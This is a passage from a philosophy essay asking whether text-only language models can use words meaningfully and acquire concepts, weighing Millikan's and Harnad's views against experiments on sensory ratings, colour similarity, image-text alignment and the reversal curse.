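Grindrod instead asks whether models meet the conditions for using language meaningfully. He first considers Evans's theory that consumers of a name need only have absorbed the information associated with it. He notes that models trained only to predict text can often classify a name in a sentence as that of a person, a place or an organisation. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in the practice of using the name, partly to settle which of several people with that name they meant. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that the later conversation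 might settle who is meant.

Millikan's theory of language requires even less for a word to be meaningful. On her view, words survive because they serve speakers and hearers, and every use of a word descends from earlier uses. What a word means on a given occasion depends on what those earlier uses were for, and need not depend on what the speaker has in mind. Earlier uses of "Peano" had no part in producing the ants' trail, so the trail means nothing. But a language model produces the name because of how people have used it, so Grindrod concludes that the model's use descends from theirs and is meaningful.

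He denies this of a very simple program that chooses each word by looking only at the one before it. He thinks a large model analyzes text in enough detail to capture why people use the words they do, but the simple program does not. It is hard to say where between the two a program's words would begin to have meaning. But of these arguments, Grindrod's uses Millikan most directly, because it applies her account of words to the words a program produces and does not need her examples of people who learn from newspapers.

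### Having the word and having the concept

If Grindrod is right, "shingles" means shingles when a chatbot writes it, but this does not show that the chatbot has the concept. The message "The train to York is late" on a railway station display is meaningful and can be true or false, even though the display has no concept of York. Conversely, Millikan thinks a dog can have a concept of its master without having any words.

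The arguments about words answer one objection to Butlin. If the words in a machine's training text already refer to things, the machine is not learning from mere shapes, and a concept it builds from them can inherit their connection with the world. But someone still has to show that the machine has built such a concept. On Millikan's account, something in the machine must have the function of recognising information about shingles as being about the same disease, storing it together and using it.

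Imagine two programs that both write, correctly, that shingles can appear decades after chickenpox. A man tells each of them that he had chickenpox as a boy and now has a band of painful blisters on one side of his chest. The first program can repeat the fact only when someone uses the word "shingles", so it has no advice for him. The second suggests that he may have shingles and should see a doctor soon, because treatment works best when it starts early. Their sentences about shingles are equally meaningful, but only the second program has combined what it learned from different texts and applied it to a new case, as the dormouse reader did when she wondered what the owls were eating. Present chatbots can do this too, which makes them much better candidates than the station display for having the concept of shingles, provided that text has also taught them what sort of thing a disease is.

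## What models trained on text have learned about things

If a model trained only on text knew what sort of thing a disease is and how people use their feet, this would be some evidence for the general claim that a thinker could acquire all its concepts through language. Researchers have run many experiments on what language models know about things, but only some bear on this claim, because several of the best-known models, including GPT-4, have also learned from images.

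### How much people smell a flower

Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate how much they experience things through each sense and by moving each part of the body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, gave the same task to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The published version, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), added Google's PaLM and Gemini. GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini also learned from images.

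The models rated 4,442 words for how strongly they relate to each of six senses and five parts of the body. They also rated words on seven other scales, such as how pleasant or how large a thing is. Asking how much "you" experience something produced responses that the model had no body, so the researchers asked about human beings instead.

GPT-3.5's ratings of pleasantness correlated 0.90 with people's, but its ratings of foot and leg movement correlated only 0.38. Since people also disagree with one another, Xu, Peng and colleagues compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well those people agreed among themselves. Neither of the text-only models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, did as well as a person on any of the eleven scales for the senses and the body. On the seven other scales, GPT-3.5 did as well as a person on four and PaLM on two. GPT-4 did as well as a person on all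 seven of these, on four of the six scales for the senses and on two of the five for parts of the body. The researchers suggest that people may seldom write about how they move, or that learning much about movement requires a body.

GPT-4's largest improvements over GPT-3.5 were on the scales most related to sight, and it also improved on touch. This suggests that learning from images helped, but the two models also differ in other ways. Xu, Peng and colleagues report that a later model, DeepSeek-V3, did about as well as GPT-4, which they take to confirm that models still struggle with the senses and the body. But DeepSeek-V3 is a text-only model, so its result suggests that better training on text could explain part of GPT-4's improvement.

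*A failure of Imagination* (2026) tested the effect of images more directly by comparing pairs of models in which only one had learned from images. The task was much easier with a picture than with a written description. The models that had learned from images were not meaningfully better at the written version. They had learned to use pictures they were given, but not to visualize what they read.

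People's reports can supply some of what text-only training leaves out. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini, a small model that accepts images, on people's ratings of about 2,400 words. For words outside the training set, the correspondence between its ratings and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words, so the model had not just memorised numbers for particular English words. But training it to answer questions about the senses improved its ratings much less. The model may have learned more about how people use a rating scale than about smells and movements.

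### From a description to a word

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested language models with a reverse dictionary task, in which a model reads a description and supplies the word. Their main model, LLaMA3-70B, had learned only to predict the next word of text. After 24 examples of the task, it gave exactly the right word for 89% of descriptions of everyday objects.

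The descriptions "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" share no words, but both should lead to "moon". A model that produces the same word for both has recognised that they concern the same thing, which is close to what Millikan means by reidentifying it. However, "moon" appeared many times in LLaMA3-70B's training data, and the model, unlike the learner in the dictionary studies, had learned its words from ordinary use as well as definitions. The experiment therefore shows that it can find a concept from a description, but not that it can acquire a new one that way.

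Xu, Zhang and colleagues then examined the model's internal activity as it read each description. By comparing these patterns, they could sort objects into broad categories such as animals and food with 91% accuracy. They could also estimate how people would rate things in a category on some feature, such as how fast various animals are. For 48 of the 52 pairs of category and feature, the estimates correlated above 0.5 with people's ratings. The estimates were worst for rating clothes by age.

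This is some evidence that text can teach substance templates. A thinker who groups newts with animals, and knows how animals differ in speed and size, has much of what she needs to ask sensible questions about a newt. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers chose which features to ask about. A better test would be whether the model itself can pick out the questions that make sense for a kind of thing that has only just been introduced to it.

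The model did less well at predicting which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out. Its internal patterns predicted 52% of their choices, compared with a third for guessing and a maximum of 68% given how often people disagree. It did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. Colour is also the topic on which people born blind differ most from sighted people.

In an earlier study, *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023) compared text-only models with Wikidata, a large public database of facts. They found that the larger models' arrangement of words more closely matched Wikidata's arrangement of the corresponding entries, and concluded that such models partly understand language. But Wikidata also consists of symbols, so Harnad could object that they had compared one set of symbols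 with another.

### The colour wheel

Colour is easier to compare with something outside language, because psychologists have measured how different colours look to people. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, took 18 common English colour words and compared how three text-only models arranged them with a standard map of colours, on which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. The correlations were modest, mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, and disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. The match was closer for warm colours than for cool ones. Simple counts of which words occur near each other also captured part of the pattern. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) notes that researchers have since reported related findings for other language models.

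Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, imagine an expedition to a planet whose inhabitants have gone, leaving only a huge archive of text. They ask how much an explorer could work out from the archive about what those beings saw and heard. To study this, they had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge how similar pairs of colours, sounds and tastes were. They identified each colour by its web colour code and each musical note by its frequency.

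For colours, every model's answers correlated above 0.6 with people's, and GPT-4's correlated at 0.84. When the researchers arranged the colours by GPT-4's answers, they got the colour wheel. The text-only GPT-3 rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do. The models did less well on taste and on timbre, the quality that makes a flute sound different from a violin. GPT-4 had also learned from images, but it improved on the earlier models about as much for pitch as for colour, so Marjieh and colleagues suspect that richer text explains the improvement.

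However, high correlations can hide large differences. Someone who knew only that reds resemble other reds and blues resemble other blues would rate most pairs roughly as sighted people do, even if they couldn't tell scarlet from crimson. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, therefore set a harder test with 93 colours. They gave a program two unlabelled tables of similarity ratings, one from people and one from a model, and had it match the colours using only the pattern of ratings.

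| Compared with people | Correlation of ratings | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (text and images) | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 (text only) | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Standard colour map | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| Chance | – | 1.1% |

GPT-3.5's correlation is not far below GPT-4's, but the program could match few of GPT-3.5's colours exactly. It often matched a colour with a similar one instead. GPT-4, the only model that passed this harder test, had learned from images. It was also stronger in other ways, so the experiment can't show whether the images made the difference.

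A model can arrange colours well and still use them oddly. Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?* describes a 2025 study led by Lisa Aziz-Zadeh. Colour-blind people and others linked colours with abstract words in very similar ways, while ChatGPT's links were consistent but differed considerably from theirs. ChatGPT often failed to make sense of new metaphors, such as a meeting that "made him burgundy", and of questions about the opposite of green. Painters were more likely than other people to draw on their experience of colour to explain new metaphors.

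### A plan of one house

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* suggests that if researchers cannot find any measurable difference between how grounded and ungrounded systems represent things, there is little reason to think grounding matters for the question at hand. Harnad could reply that researchers have found differences where he would expect them. The text-only models in the rating study did worst on the senses and the body, and LLaMA3-70B did worst on colour and texture. He could add that a model with perfect ratings for the smell of roses still couldn't pick out a rose by its smell.

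A follower of Millikan would say that these experiments mostly measure a model's conception of flowers or colours, not what its concepts are about. If GPT-3.5 is wrong about how much people use their legs to play football, it may just be wrong about football, as some blind participants were wrong about whether elephants have fur.

By the same reasoning, a close match would not show that a model's states are about the right things. Suppose a builder puts up fifty identical houses and a surveyor draws a plan of number twelve. The plan fits all fifty equally well, but it is a plan of number twelve because that is the house he measured. If he had misplaced a wall, the plan would still be of number twelve, only inaccurate, even if it fit a house in the next street perfectly. Similarly, comparing patterns doesn't show where a model's information came from or what its states are for.

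The experiments with colour and pitch show that text carries a good deal of information about how things look and sound, even if learning it takes far more text than anyone could read. This counts against opponents of the general claim who suggest that text carries almost no such information. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, point out that if language contains so much sensory information, it becomes hard to tell whether people learned something from words or through their senses.

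### Pictures and captions

Some researchers have compared text-only models with networks trained only on images. If the two kinds of network group things in the same way despite being trained separately, this might be because both have learned how things are in the world. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) found a partial match between four families of text-only models and three kinds of vision network. The match was closer for some words than for others, depending partly on how common a word was and how many meanings it had. They presented this as evidence against Bender and Koller's view that language models cannot connect words with the world.

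In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, whether they learn from text, images or sound. To test it, they took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision network treated as most similar, and for its caption, the ten others that a language model treated as most similar. They counted how many picture-caption pairs were represented on both lists, and reported that the overlap was larger for better language models.

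Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with OpenLlama, a text-only model. On average, the two lists shared 13.5% of their items, compared with about 1% by chance. But when the search covered 15 million pictures instead of about a thousand, the overlap fell to 0.8%. This is still far more than chance, but the two networks rarely had the same close neighbours.

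Koepke and colleagues explain this with pictures of cars. In a small collection, the picture most like a given car may be the only other car, so both networks match the two. In a large collection, the vision network may match the car to one photographed from the same angle, while the language model matches it to a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers lengthened the lists of closest matches in proportion to the size of the collection, agreement stayed about the same. Agreement between networks trained on the same kind of data also held steady as the collection grew. The researchers conclude that networks learn the same broad categories from text and images, but not the same finer distinctions.

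They also found that agreement stops improving with the most recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that whether it stops depends on the captions. With careful descriptions written by people, language models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge still agreed more with a vision network (a correlation of 0.66 across 21 models). With Wikipedia's short and often uninformative captions, the correlation was 0.46. Skill at mathematics did not predict agreement. In the best cases, just over 30% of the items on the two lists were the same, whereas two vision networks or two language models could share about half. Text-only models and vision networks therefore agree more than the early results suggested, but much less than networks of the same kind do.

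*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) studies what happens when a text-only model gains something like sight. The researchers trained models of five sizes on text, then connected them to a vision network and trained them further with pictures. They argue that the models had already learned things from text that helped them with images. This resembles Molyneux's question about a blind person who gains sight, although the models practised with pictures before the test. Koepke and colleagues mention earlier work that linked a vision network and a language model with a very simple mathematical mapping, but that mapping still had to be worked out from examples of pictures matched with words.

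Harnad could say the same about the test with the two lists. It works only because sighted people have already done the grounding by pairing each picture with a caption. On his view, the agreement shows that the people who wrote the text had sorted things by looking at them.

A follower of Millikan could explain why text and images agree on broad categories. Cats share many properties because they are a real kind, so both photographs of cats and sentences about cats will show that cats belong together. The angle from which a car is photographed doesn't help predict what else is true of the car, which would explain why sentences are seldom grouped by angle. But the agreement doesn't show that anything in the language model has the function of tracking cats. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about networks that only predict images, it may not show this about the vision network either.

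### Storing a fact and finding it again

Other experiments test whether a language model can store a fact about a thing and use it later, which is what Millikan thinks concepts are for. The researchers were not testing her theory, so applying their results to it is a further step.

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3, a text-only model, further training on sentences about invented people. Some sentences gave the name first, for example that Daphne Barrington is the director of a film called *A Journey Through Time*. GPT-3 could later supply the description about half the time when given such a name, but it almost never supplied the name when given the description. When the training sentences gave the description first, GPT-3 could supply the right name for a description about 97% of the time, but almost never the description for a name. GPT-4 showed a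 similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent.

The sentence about Barrington is about both a film and a woman. GPT-3 seems to have stored such sentences only as facts about the person, since it could retrieve them only from the person's name. In Millikan's terms, it had used each sentence to learn about one substance but not the other. People also remember things better in the order they learned them, and few can recite the alphabet backwards. But someone who remembers which film a director made can usually say who directed that film.

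A model can usually answer in either direction when the question includes the sentence stating the fact, so GPT-3's failure does not show that it was unable to connect the film with Barrington at all. The difficulty is in storing a fact during training so that the model can retrieve it from either name.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2023) trained small text-only models on biographies of invented people to study how models store facts. When each biography appeared in only one wording, a model could learn to repeat it but usually could not answer a question about where the person was born. It usually could when the same facts appeared in several wordings and orders. With this variation, the researchers could also read a person's details from the model's internal activity as soon as it had processed the name. The benefit of varied wording fits Millikan's view that a thinker must recognise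 the same thing through varied appearances.

Models can also combine facts from different documents, though unreliably. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, a text-only model, on the distances between well-known cities and one identified only as City 50337. No single document gave enough information to identify it. Afterwards, the model could answer questions about City 50337 and say that it was Paris, which is like discovering that two names refer to the same thing.

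Other combinations proved harder. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans (2024) taught a text-only Llama model invented facts in separate documents, such as who a man's wife was and where she was born. Asked where the man's wife was born, the model did no better than chance if it had to answer at once, but it was usually right if it could first write down who she was. Unlike the hungry person who stores two facts about yogurt under different symbols and never connects them, the model could connect its facts once it had written the first one down.

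Leading models in 2026 usually reason in writing before they answer, which helps with questions like the one about the man's wife. It helps less with the reversal problem, because a model can't write down a fact it can't recall. At best it can list likely people and check each one. Part of the problem comes from training models to predict words from left to right. LLaDA, a 2025 model trained to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, could recall the line before a given line of poetry nearly as well as the line after it.

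A defender of grounding could argue that a thinker who had met Barrington would not lose track of her when a sentence was reversed. That may be so, but LLaDA had no more contact with the world than GPT-3 did, so its result suggests that much of the difficulty lies in how models learn from sentences. A follower of Millikan could reply that abilities are fallible, and that a model that can use a fact in only one direction has part of the ability Millikan describes. The follower would also expect the ability to be better developed for things that appear in many different sentences in a model's training text, as molybdenum and shingles do for most models.

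These experiments come closer to Millikan's theory than comparisons of patterns do, but they can't show by themselves what a model's concepts refer to, either. Daphne Barrington does not exist, so a model that stored every sentence about her and combined them all without a mistake would be in the position of the eighteenth-century reader who reasoned well about phlogiston. But the distances given for City 50337 in the training documents were real distances from Paris. If the model has a concept of that city, it is a concept of Paris, and would be even if the model had never worked out which city it was.
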